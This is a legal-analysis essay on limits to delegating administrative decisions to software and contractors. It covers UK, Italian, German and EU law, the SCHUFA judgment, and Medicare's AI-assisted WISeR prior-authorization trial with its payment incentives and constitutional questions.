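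Aged Care Insite (2026) reported in August that a bill to restore the override had passed the Senate that year, but that the government had moved to shut down debate on it. The department chose to let assessors reopen and amend a completed assessment. Critics call this change a workaround in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Assessors can now correct the answers but still cannot override the result. This helps when an answer was entered incorrectly, but when every answer is accurate and the result still looks wrong, it tempts assessors to alter the answers to get the funding they think is right.

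### The United Kingdom

British courts have long accepted that a minister can "decide" a case without seeing it. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food company objected that a civil servant had ordered the wartime requisition of its factory, although the power belonged to senior office-holders. The Court of Appeal rejected the objection because ministers have too many functions to perform in person. Under the Carltona principle, an official's decision is the minister's own, so in theory no delegation takes place, and the minister answers to Parliament for the decision. This contrasts sharply with the duty to hear in the first *Morgan* ruling, seven years earlier.

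The principle does not apply if a statute requires the minister to consider the matter personally. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Gerry Adams, the Northern Irish politician, for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s. The order detaining him was invalid because a junior minister had considered the case when the law required the Secretary of State to do so.

It is doubtful that Carltona covers software, because the principle depends on an official who works for the minister and can answer to superiors for a bad decision. Parliament removed the doubt for social security in section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, which allows the minister's decisions to be made by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Like section 6A in Australia, it sets no separate limit for decisions that involve judgment.

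Contractors needed a statute as well, because they are not the minister's officials. Under the Deregulation and Contracting Out Act 1994, a minister can make an order allowing outsiders to perform functions that officials could perform. An authorization lasts for up to ten years, the minister can revoke it at any time, and the law generally treats the contractor's acts as the minister's. Section 71 excludes four kinds of function, with some exceptions:

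- exercising the jurisdiction of courts, or of tribunals that wield the state's judicial power
- functions that would necessarily interfere with or affect an individual's liberty
- powers to enter, search or seize property
- making subordinate legislation, the detailed rules that ministers issue under a statute

This list is much shorter than the American lists of inherently governmental functions, but it limits the minister's legal power, so a person affected by an unlawful order could ask a court to set it aside. Parliament can still allow more contracting out by separate legislation, as it did for private prisons in 1991. The exclusions apply only to contracting out, so section 71 would not stop a department from running its own program to choose which homes to search. The department would still have to show that the search power allowed a computer to make that choice.

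## Italy, Germany and EU law on fully automated decisions

Australian and British social security law lets computers make decisions, and does not distinguish those that need only calculation from those that need judgment. Italian, German and EU law restrict decisions that software makes alone, and the people affected can ask a court to enforce the restrictions. Italian judges developed Italy's restrictions in a long dispute over where schoolteachers would work.

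### The Italian teachers' postings

A 2015 Italian school reform included a nationwide plan to hire teachers permanently. The education ministry used software to match the teachers to posts. The software applied fixed if/then rules, so its behavior was completely determined in advance (Galetta and Pinotti, 2023, *Automation and Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems in the Italian Public Administration*).

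A group of teachers on the hiring lists in Bari, in southern Italy, had asked to work in upper secondary schools. The software assigned them to lower secondary schools in distant provinces, in subjects they had never taught. A few weeks later, in the next phase of the same plan, lower-ranked teachers got posts in their home province and chosen subject. The statute required the ministry to go through each teacher's preferred provinces in order, and nobody could explain how the software had produced these results.

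The regional administrative court for Lazio dismissed the Bari teachers' claim in 2016, but in 2018 it ruled against the ministry in a case about an automated procedure for transferring teachers. It held that no real administrative activity had taken place, because the ministry had left the whole procedure to an "impersonal algorithm". The court repeated this in a ruling of May 27, 2019, which La Nuova Procedura Civile's *No all'utilizzo di algoritmi nei procedimenti amministrativi* (2019) reproduces. In the court's view, no procedure was large or complicated enough to justify leaving it entirely to an algorithm. Italian law gives people the right to take part in a procedure, see the file and receive reasons, and the court thought an algorithm could never secure those rights, however carefully it was programmed.

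Like the majority in *Pintarich*, the Lazio court required human thought before it would recognize an official act. Taken literally, its ruling would have stopped the ministry from fully automating even the ranking of applicants by points.

### The Council of State's two rulings

The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, had taken a different view seven weeks earlier. In *Cons. Stato Sez. VI, n. 2270* (2019), it upheld the Bari teachers' appeal but encouraged agencies to automate large, standardized procedures that rely on verifiable data and involve no discretion. It reasoned that automation makes such procedures faster and removes the risk that a negligent or dishonest official will interfere.

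The court treated the software itself as an administrative act. People write the rule and the machine only applies it, so the rule must meet the same legal standards as any other. Officials have to exercise any discretion when they design the program, because a computer has none. The program must therefore contain a reasonable answer for every possible case, "even the most improbable".

The ministry lost because nobody could understand how the software had assigned the posts, which the court held was enough to invalidate the procedure. An agency must be able to say who wrote an algorithm, how they developed it, what priorities it follows and which data it uses. It must also translate the formula into a legal rule that citizens and judges can read. The ministry could have done this because the software followed fixed rules.

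The demand that a program have an answer for every case is harder to meet. Smuha (2024), in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, argues that no programmer can foresee every situation. Her example is a Belgian rule that lets migrants apply for a residence permit from within the country in "exceptional circumstances". The legislature chose a broad term so that officials could respond to unforeseen events. A program would need a list of exceptional circumstances and would treat anything not on it as ordinary.

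The Council of State returned to the subject that December, when the ministry appealed against one of the Lazio court's 2018 rulings. In *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019) it upheld the result but replaced the reasoning. It disapproved of the lower court's allusions to Orwell, and thought it wrong to apply every detail of a pre-digital procedure law to algorithms. Instead it drew three principles from EU law:

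- **Knowability:** people have a right to know that an automated process concerns them, and to receive meaningful information about its logic.
- **Non-exclusivity:** if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, there must be a human contribution capable of checking, validating or rejecting the automated result.
- **Non-discrimination:** the agency must correct inaccurate data and prevent discriminatory effects, for example by race, religion or health.

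The court also refused to let software companies rely on commercial secrecy, because a company that supplies a tool for exercising public power accepts the transparency that goes with it. In Houston, by contrast, the judge let the vendor keep its formula secret and left it to the school district to stop using the scores for dismissals.

The two rulings differ on discretion. In April the court wrote that agencies certainly cannot delegate discretion to software. In December it saw no reason in principle to bar algorithms from discretionary decisions, and thought they could help with technical judgments in particular. The December ruling narrows this difference by also requiring that the body holding the power be able to check whether the result is logical and lawful.

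The December ruling approves of software that leads "directly to the final decision" on postings, but also requires that somebody be able to reject the result. The court did not say whether a person must look at each posting or only correct mistakes when teachers complain. It did not need to, because the ministry lost again for lack of transparency. Non-exclusivity is the principle that comes closest to reserving decisions for humans, but the teachers did not win on it.

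These protections also depend on how a court classifies the ministry's act. Marongiu's *Italian Latium Regional Administrative Tribunal, Decision no. 8384, 16 may 2023* reports a ruling that the ministry acts as an employer when it uses software to place substitute teachers, so the resulting acts fall under private law. Challenges therefore go to the ordinary courts, which did not develop these protections.

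### What Italian statutes reserve for people

The Italian government has since put the three principles into the 2023 code on public contracts, which it issued under powers delegated by parliament. Article 30, reproduced in *Della digitalizzazione del ciclo di vita dei contratti* (2023), directs contracting authorities to automate their work where possible, including with AI. They must ensure the source code is available, publish a list of the tools they use, and keep a person in the process who can check, validate or reject an automated decision. A separate article encourages automated evaluation of bids. The code's focus on whether anyone can overrule the software differs from that of American procurement rules, which address whether a contractor or a federal employee chooses the winner.

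Italy's AI law of September 2025 is broader. The official text, Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), sets stricter limits for courts than for agencies. Under Article 14, agencies may use AI only to support their decisions. That use must respect the decision-making power of the person, who remains solely responsible for the outcome. Under Article 15, every court decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing orders is "always reserved" to the magistrate.

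Article 15 creates a clear reserved function, because it specifies the decisions and who must make them. Article 14 is weaker because it sets no minimum amount of review, and an official who signs whatever the system proposes is still "solely responsible" for it. This could make things worse, since the official takes the blame for a result the software determined.

The 2025 law may not cover the software that led to the litigation. It takes its definition of AI from the EU's AI Act, whose preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The teachers' program seems to be such a system, so the Council of State's principles would still govern a similar program.

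### Germany's line between rules and discretion

Germany limits full automation by type of decision. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, covers administrative acts, which are binding decisions on individual cases. According to the text in lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, automatic equipment may issue such an act entirely by itself only if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment".

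In German law, discretion is an official's freedom to choose what to do once a statute's conditions are met, and the word "may" usually signals it. A margin of assessment is freedom in judging whether those conditions are met. It exists only where courts defer to the official's judgment, as they do when an examiner grades an essay.

German households pay a flat public broadcasting fee, and a household that falls behind receives a notice of what it owes. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets the regional broadcaster issue these notices fully automatically, on the same condition that no discretion or margin of assessment exists. The program multiplies the fee by the number of unpaid months, and an official doing the same work would have no discretion either.

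Suppose a federal agency gave a museum €50,000 for an exhibition and the museum spent €15,000 of it on the roof. Under section 49 of the same Act, the agency "may" revoke a grant if the recipient did not use it for its intended purpose. An official must decide whether to reclaim all, part or none of the money, and might take into account that the roof was leaking onto the exhibits. Software could flag the roof invoice and calculate the interest, but it could not issue the revocation by itself.

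Some German scholars consider this too strict. They would let an agency program its usual approach to discretion, provided that an official handles unusual cases. This resembles the Council of State's idea of exercising discretion at the design stage, and it has the same weakness, because the program has to detect which cases are unusual. Section 24 of the Act helps a little by requiring an agency that uses automatic equipment to consider relevant facts that a person has supplied and the automated procedure would miss.

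The German rule also permits more automation than it first appears to. German courts generally treat a question such as whether someone is "unable to work" as having one correct answer, which judges can review in full. Finding that the worker with the damaged spine can still work would therefore involve no discretion under German law, even if two doctors disagreed about it. The rule's limit depends on where courts defer to officials, which is a poor guide to how much human judgment a case needs.

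Section 35a would not govern the worker's claim, because Germany's social security code has its own rule, which allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. The tax code has a similar rule. A disputed back injury is probably such a reason, but the agency has to notice it first.

### Germany's constitutional rule on public servants

Article 33(4) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, requires the state, as a rule, to entrust the regular exercise of sovereign authority to public servants in a "relationship of service and loyalty" under public law. In practice this means career civil servants, so the rule can exclude the state's ordinary employees as well as private companies.

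The Federal Constitutional Court applied it in January 2012 to a secure psychiatric hospital in the state of Hesse, which held offenders whom courts had committed for treatment. A limited company owned by a public body ran the hospital. After one patient had an aggressive outburst, nursing staff locked him in his room. He argued that only civil servants could use that kind of force.

The court agreed that locking him in was an exercise of sovereign authority and that Article 33(4) applied. But the article's words "as a rule" allow exceptions, and the court found this one justified. The company was wholly publicly owned, so competition and profit did not influence how staff treated patients. Running the hospital together with ordinary psychiatric clinics also helped with training and recruitment. The court added that saving money would not have been enough by itself. Israel's Supreme Court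 had also found savings insufficient in 2009, but the Israeli company was meant to make a profit.

Article 33(4) is a better model for limiting delegation than for limiting software. A program is not a public servant, so if it exercises sovereign authority, the state needs a reason for an exception. But an agency can answer that its officials exercise the authority and use the program as a tool. The 2012 case does not help decide between these descriptions, because only humans were involved in locking the door.

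### Article 22 of the GDPR

EU law addresses fully automated decisions through data protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. It binds companies and most public bodies. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police and prosecutors.

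Article 22 has three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorizes the decision and provides suitable safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Government agencies mostly need the exception for decisions authorized by law, where the legislature chooses the safeguards.

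The obvious way around the word "solely" is to have an official approve each result. To prevent this, the EU's data protection authorities finalized guidelines in 2018 that require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

Formal authority to reject a system's proposal may not be enough. Smuha points out that officials have targets for closing files quickly and may not know enough about a system to challenge it. Vinge and Fjaestad (2025), in *Algorithmic Rule*, a collection of essays on AI in public administration, write that employees often find it difficult or impossible to reject an automated proposal. When that happens, they argue, there is no real difference between a system supporting a decision and making it.

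### The SCHUFA judgment

On December 7, 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a version of this problem in a case about credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to banks and other businesses. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weight it gave to each factor, which it considered a trade secret. It also said that it only provided information to its customers, who made the decisions.

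The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court reasoned as follows:

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning in the GDPR and can include the result of a calculation.
2. SCHUFA produced the score by automated processing alone.
3. The score significantly affected the applicant, because the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case.

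The court was also concerned that applicants could be left without an explanation if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would not have made a decision. The bank would have to explain its refusal but would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

A bank employee's signature does not change this analysis, because the Court of Justice looked at what determined the outcome in practice and asked how often a low score led the bank to refuse. In *Consumers' Research*, by contrast, it was enough that the agency could legally refuse, however readily it approved. An American court applying that ruling would ask whether the bank was able to refuse.

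If the worker's benefits agency were in an EU country, the company that scored the claim would be in much the same position as SCHUFA. If the district officers nearly always follow the score, the score itself probably counts as the decision, and it is unlawful unless a statute authorizes it with suitable safeguards. The worker could complain to the data protection authority and demand an explanation from the company. It is less certain that the refusal itself would be invalid, because the GDPR has no rule on what happens to an official decision that relied on an unlawful score.

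The test is also hard to apply. If officers depart from the score in only 20 of 1,000 cases, they may be signing without reading, or they may be reading every file and finding that the score is usually right. A court cannot tell which from the departure rate alone, so it would need other evidence, such as logs of how long officers spent on each file.

### Later rulings and proposed changes

Two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the test to a public agency. The national employment service planned to use a program that sorted job seekers by their chances of finding work, and the result would influence the support they received. A lower court had allowed this because counselors would make the final decision. The Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside because the counselors' final say was not enough to settle the case. The lower court first had to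 find out how far their choices would depend on the program's result.

The Court of Justice returned to credit scoring in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used their data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the scoring company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. The Council of State had been stricter with companies that supply public bodies, giving no weight to their secrecy.

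In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The new text would list the circumstances in which fully automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The package needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The change to Article 22 would mainly affect banks, insurers and other businesses, because the exception for decisions authorized by law would stay much the same.

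The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already gone further with a 2025 statute that generally permits fully automated decisions with safeguards. The statute keeps the stricter approach mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

### Whether the exceptions empty the rules

Critics often say that legislatures can override these limits whenever they want. *Considerazioni sul procedimento di reclutamento algoritmico*, an Italian article on automated recruitment, describes Article 22 as a general ban and notes that commentators pointed out its many exceptions from the start. Section 35a is ordinary statute law, so a later statute can depart from it, as the separate rules for tax and social security show. A government that wants to automate benefit refusals can usually get the legislation it needs.

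The best reply is that requiring legislation still has practical effects. If a minister has to ask parliament for permission to automate, opponents learn of the plan beforehand and can demand safeguards. Without that requirement, agencies tend to automate quietly. Galetta and Pinotti found that automation in Italy rests mostly on internal circulars that outsiders can hardly obtain, and that agencies often do not tell people they use it. They argue that Italy's general law on administrative procedure lets agencies automate the steps leading up to a decision, but not the decision itself.

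An authorizing statute must also meet the GDPR's conditions, and judges can check whether it does. In SCHUFA, the German court that referred the case seriously doubted that a national provision on credit scoring was compatible with EU law, and the Court of Justice left that court to check.

The remaining protection depends on the safeguards. A right to request human review helps only people who know about it and have the energy to use it. EU law on airline passenger data is stricter. Police may use an automated system to search passengers' details for possible terrorists and serious criminals, but a person must individually review each match before the authorities act on it. In a 2022 judgment on that law, the Court of Justice noted that this review had cleared at least five out of every six people the system identified in 2018 and 2019.

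## Private companies using AI to review Medicare requests

Since January 2026, private companies have used AI tools to review some treatment requests under Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older and some disabled people. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) trial runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It could affect nearly 6.5 million patients, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* (2026). The trial is a useful test of present US law because patients' requests to the government go through both a company and its software.

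WISeR covers original Medicare, in which the government pays for each service and doctors have seldom needed approval in advance. Private insurers were already deciding claims there as regional contractors, processing and paying bills for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge. CMS now also uses six technology companies, one per state, to review 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators.

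### From a doctor's request to a denial

Suppose a doctor in Ohio wants to give a patient a steroid injection in the spine. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the request goes through these steps:

1. The doctor sends the request and medical records to Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, or to the regional claims contractor, which forwards them.
2. Innovaccer checks the records against Medicare's existing coverage rules, using software and its clinicians. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if delay could endanger the patient.
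3. If the request meets the rules, Innovaccer approves it provisionally for 120 days.
4. If it appears not to, a clinician must carry out a medical review and confirm this before Innovaccer refuses.
5. Innovaccer must explain the refusal in detail. The doctor may resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise.
6. If the doctor gives the injection anyway, the claims contractor denies the claim. The doctor or patient can then appeal.

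A doctor may also treat the patient without asking first. The claims contractor then holds the bill while the company reviews the records, and pays or denies it according to the company's conclusion.

Nobody can appeal a refusal until Medicare has denied a claim, so the patient must have the treatment first. The doctor has to warn the patient beforehand that Medicare may not pay, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. If the patient cannot risk having to pay the bill, the only option is to have the request resubmitted. Appeals go through Medicare's ordinary five-level process. Private contractors decide the first two levels, a government administrative law judge hears the third, a federal appeals council the fourth, and a federal court the fifth.

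The companies employ the clinicians who review refusals, according to CMS's *WISeR Provider Fact Sheet*. Virtix Health, the company for Washington State, says its technology does not issue denials. A human therefore makes every refusal on medical grounds, but that human is not a public official. The guide sets no minimum time for the review and does not require clinicians to form a view before they see the software's output. It requires clinician review only for refusals, and CMS wants companies to move toward "auto-approvals" where possible.

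CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that the agency can audit the companies, demand corrective plans, withhold payment or remove a company from the program. The guide describes no step at which CMS approves or reverses an individual determination. If the guide conflicts with the agreements the companies signed, the agreements prevail.

### How the companies earn their money

A company earns nothing for an approval. For each refusal that stands, CMS takes the average Medicare spending on that service in the area, subtracts a percentage for claims that the regional contractors were already denying, and pays the company 25% of the rest. A poor quality score reduces the payment by 5% or 10%.

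If the average was $8,000 and contractors had been denying 10% of such claims, the company would earn a quarter of $7,200, or $1,800. With the worst possible quality score, it would still earn $1,620.

CMS argues that other rules discourage wrong refusals. The company loses its payment if the doctor wins approval by resubmitting the request or appealing. It earns only one payment per patient for a given service, however many times the doctor asks, and it pays for every review. These rules should make a company careful about refusals that a doctor will contest. They do much less to discourage wrong refusals that nobody contests, because the company earns the same amount whether or not the patient needed the treatment.

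### Approvals, refusals and delays

Most of the detailed evidence comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the program. In September, EFF published about 1,000 pages of records, which show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months and that Virtix refused more requests than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days.

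Officials put the initial approval rate in Texas at 62%, rising to 84% after human review. The rate in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to original Medicare, is above 92%. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) cites the Texas figures from the Washington Post as a sign that the AI refuses too many requests. They could also mean that the software approves the clear cases and sends the rest to clinicians, as CMS designed the program to work. The comparison with Medicare Advantage is also rough, because CMS chose services with a history of overuse.

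*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of over 800 more pages in October. They included letters in which CMS questioned four of the six companies, as Hanson describes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. In February, Genzeon, the New Jersey company, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. In March, CMS told Virtix that doctors had received blank or incomplete letters and that its "denial patterns" raised questions.

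Delays are better documented than wrong refusals. An April survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks. None of these figures measures how many refusals were wrong, and Hanson points out that the letters do not show that patients lost care they needed.

### The arguments over the program

CMS's case begins with doctors, who also have a financial interest in the decision because Original Medicare pays them for each service. CMS's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), the notice that launched WISeR, cites an estimate that waste accounts for a quarter of US health spending. It also cites a study linking as many as 6,700 premature deaths to treatment by providers whom the government later prosecuted for fraud or abuse. An earlier trial of advance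 approval for regular ambulance trips reduced spending without measurable harm to patients.

The agency adds that WISeR does not change what Medicare covers. Doctors who ask before providing a service learn whether Medicare is likely to pay for it, and those with an approval rate of at least 90% can earn an exemption from review.

Critics object mainly to the payment formula. The American Medical Association warned CMS that paying companies according to the services they deny creates a clear risk of refusals "in pursuit of savings". It also warned that software trained on outdated or biased data could unfairly deny care to some groups of patients. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients have called the trial "horrendous".

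Both sides are right about incentives. Paying providers for each service encourages too much treatment, and paying reviewers for each refusal encourages too little. A flat fee per review would have avoided the incentive to refuse care while keeping the check on excessive treatment. CMS already pays the regional contractors' review costs.

### Congress and the courts

In May 2026, GAO concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* that CMS's notice was a rule, which CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance and that a voluntary model does not change anyone's rights. GAO answered that the model is voluntary for the companies but largely not for doctors in the six states, who must accept a company's review before either treatment or payment.

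The finding gave opponents a faster route to a vote, but in July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the program. Some Republicans also opposed the program. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had unanimously adopted an amendment barring federal spending on WISeR, according to Fierce Healthcare's *House Appropriations Committee takes aim at CMS' WISeR pilot*, but the bill containing the amendment stalled. Hanson reports that the temporary funding law keeping the program running expires on December 11, 2026, so opponents could try again in the next spending bill.

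GAO's conclusion probably does not help a patient in court, because the Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing whether an agency complied with it. EFF's suit asks only for records, so it will not decide whether CMS may delegate these decisions. The rest of this section therefore offers arguments about how the existing tests apply to WISeR, rather than settled law.

### Analysis: inherently governmental functions

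CMS could argue that the procurement rules do not apply. The Federal Acquisition Regulation covers purchases, and CMS describes its share-of-savings payments as replacing "the traditional acquisition-based approach". If that argument succeeded, an agency could avoid the ban on contracting out reserved work by changing how it pays for the work. That is a good reason to reject the argument, but the regulation's text may support CMS.

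If the rules do apply, the nature-of-the-function test probably does not rule out WISeR, because checking whether an injection meets coverage rules is very different from arresting or sentencing someone.

The discretion test is harder to pass. Deciding whether a patient's condition justifies a treatment takes judgment, and a refusal commits the government not to pay unless someone overturns it. In the program's favor, Medicare's coverage rules set a range of acceptable decisions, and CMS tells the companies to apply its documentation requirements uniformly. The program is weakest on the test's last step, which covers oversight and final approval. CMS audits the companies' work, but no official approves individual refusals. A patient first reaches a government decision-maker at the third level of appeal.

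The regional contractors can answer this objection because Congress has expressly authorized them to decide claims. It is less clear that the WISeR companies can rely on such authorization.

For refusals, the AI does not affect the result, because a company that used only doctors and paper files would raise the same questions. The AI matters more for approvals, which can commit public money without anyone exercising judgment. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was not ready and that the company would automatically approve every request until it was. This was good for patients in Ohio, but a company had in effect chosen to suspend the government's policy there. The guide also does not specify which requests the software may approve alone once it works. A company that sets the threshold for those approvals makes a choice much like the choice of pass mark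 in the case of the worker with the damaged spine.

### Analysis: statutory authority

Under *U.S. Telecom*, an agency needs affirmative evidence that Congress allowed it to delegate a power to outsiders. CMS relies on section 1115A of the Social Security Act, which lets the health secretary test "innovative payment and service delivery models" and waive Medicare requirements when a test requires it. In its notice, CMS waived any provision that could be read to restrict who performs advance approvals.

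A challenger could reply that a waiver removes a restriction but does not grant a power. GAO's analysis supports the factual part of this argument. GAO found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from the regional contractors to the companies, and that the contractors must follow the companies' determinations. CMS therefore could not easily claim, as agencies usually do, that the outsiders only give advice.

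CMS still seems to have the better argument. Congress gave it broad power to run experiments with outside participants, and private insurers had already been deciding Medicare claims for decades. Section 1115A also bars courts from reviewing the choice of models and participants, or a model's design. A challenger would have to show that WISeR falls outside the section, or bring a constitutional claim, which courts are reluctant to treat as barred.

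A narrower argument is that CMS should have invited public comment first. GAO cites a 1982 appeals court ruling that changing who decides Medicare claims substantially affected the home health agencies that submitted them. Arkansas lost its home care case over a similar omission. If this argument succeeded, CMS would need a new rulemaking but could then adopt the same program.

Using AI does not change who holds the power. It may help CMS, however, because the statute favors "innovative" models, and paying companies to refuse claims would look much more like ordinary contracting without the AI.

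### Analysis: the subordination test

CMS has a good deal of authority and surveillance over the companies. It writes or approves the coverage rules, audits decisions, and can remove a company. The letters from early 2026 show that it used some of these powers within weeks.

But in *Consumers' Research*, the private company's projections had no effect until the agency had a chance to change them. A WISeR refusal takes effect without CMS seeing it, which makes the program closer to the horseracing cases. The program would probably survive under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, because government judges can later decide the claim afresh and CMS can tighten the rules at any time. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning is less favorable. *Alpine* allows later review only where the agency can still undo the harm, so under its approach the result would depend on the patient. An appeal can reimburse a patient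 who paid for an injection, but it cannot undo the harm to one who spent months in pain without it.

The government could also make an argument that was unavailable in those cases: the WISeR companies decide whether the government will pay for something, whereas the horseracing authority regulates people. A court might hold that the private nondelegation doctrine has little to do with payment decisions.

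AI makes surveillance of these companies harder in practice, because an auditor who reads a refusal letter may not learn why the software sent that case to a clinician and approved a similar one. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning, however, the agency's legal power matters more than how well the agency uses it. CMS could probably satisfy the test by keeping the right to inspect the software and overrule its results.

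### Analysis: due process

The closest precedent is *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), which also concerned private companies deciding Medicare claims. Patients who disagreed with an insurer's decision on a doctor's bill could ask the insurer to reconsider. If at least $100 was in dispute, they could then have a hearing before an officer the insurer had chosen. They could not appeal further.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this system. It presumed that the hearing officers were unbiased unless somebody proved a conflict of interest. The federal government paid for both the claims and the officers' salaries, so the insurers had no financial interest in refusing claims, and the Court saw no reason to suspect the officers they chose. It also found no proof that government judges would make fewer mistakes.

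WISeR gives patients better appeals than they had in 1982, when the Court decided *McClure*, because they can eventually reach a government judge and a court. But it protects them much less against bias. The Court in *McClure* was reassured that the people deciding claims had no financial stake in refusing them, whereas the companies in WISeR earn money only from refusals. Their payment formula looks more like the one in *Tumey v. Ohio*, where a mayor who tried cases received fees only when he convicted.

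CMS could reply that the companies make first decisions and do not hold hearings. The Supreme Court has tolerated financial incentives more in officials who bring cases than in those who judge them, as in *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980). But in *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), it held that the chance of a new trial later did not excuse a biased judge at the first one. A WISeR reviewer applies legal criteria to a medical record and reaches a result that the claims contractor must follow. This resembles judging, but the process is very different from a trial.

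Medicare already pays its "recovery auditors" a share of the overpayments they find. GAO points out that they review claims only after Medicare has paid, so their incentive cannot delay anyone's treatment.

A patient might also lose before a court reached the question of bias. In *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance Co. v. Sullivan* (1999), injured workers in Pennsylvania challenged a system that let insurers withhold payment while reviewers checked the workers' treatment. The Court held that the workers had no property right to payment until they had shown that the treatment was reasonable and necessary. A patient asking Medicare for advance approval has not yet shown this either.

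The objection to the companies' pay would be equally strong if they used no AI, but the software matters more to the other parts of due process. Refusal letters must give reasons that a doctor can answer, and the *Mathews* balancing test includes the risk of error. If clinicians nearly always confirm what the software suggests, their review does little to reduce that risk, and the software's error rate becomes the main issue. EFF has asked CMS for any tests of the software's accuracy, but wrote in September that important questions about how the systems work remained unanswered.

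## Extending the doctrines to AI: arguments and proposals

Most of the legal objections to the Medicare trial concern the companies, not their software. Courts could limit the software itself by extending the existing limits on delegation to cover it, an approach scholars have debated for about a decade. Congress could instead write a new limit, an option several recent proposals address.

### The argument that AI passes the constitutional tests

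In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) accept that courts have always assumed that anyone who receives delegated power will be human. They think the assumption matters less than it seems, because people choose a machine-learning program's data and set its goal by writing the "objective function", the quantity that the program is designed to maximize or minimize.

Their most ambitious example is a federal workplace safety agency that automates the choice of a new rule:

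1. Officials write several possible rules in advance.
2. Programmers build a simulation of the employers, each of which tries to maximize its profit.
3. Machine learning predicts how the simulated employers would respond to each rule, for example by complying or ignoring it.
4. The program selects the rule whose predicted effects score best on a goal that the agency has set.

Coglianese and Lehr expect this to work only for some rules, because agencies seldom have data on how a market behaves under a rule that does not yet exist.

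Coglianese and Lai restate two constitutional arguments. On the public nondelegation doctrine, they note that courts have accepted an intelligible principle as loose as "public interest, convenience, and necessity". A program needs a more precise goal because somebody has to state it mathematically, so they conclude that automation could make agencies more accountable. On the private nondelegation doctrine, they argue that courts distrust private bodies because such bodies may serve themselves, as the large coal producers could, whereas an algorithm has no business of its own to favor.

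The first argument probably has the right conclusion but the wrong reasoning. The intelligible-principle test concerns what Congress told the agency, so a programmer cannot cure a vague statute by later specifying a precise goal. A precise goal may also differ from the statutory one. Suppose the disability agency trains a program to predict which claims its officers approved in the past. That goal is precise, but the statutory test is whether a claimant is unable to work. If officers were too strict on back injuries, the program will be too.

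The argument fits language models poorly. Developers train them toward mathematical goals, but those goals are to predict text and produce answers that score well, and they don't concern the subject of any statute. An official then adds an instruction in ordinary words. When DOGE asked ChatGPT whether grants related "at all to DEI", nobody had defined DEI.

### Opacity, misalignment and the supplier's interests

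Bell (2021) identifies three principles of administrative law that AI strains. Agencies should judge people individually by announced criteria, regulations should connect means to ends rationally, and outsiders should be able to review decisions. A model that relies on unexpected correlations and is hard to inspect makes all three harder to satisfy. Bell expects this to hold back agencies' most ambitious plans for AI, at least for now.

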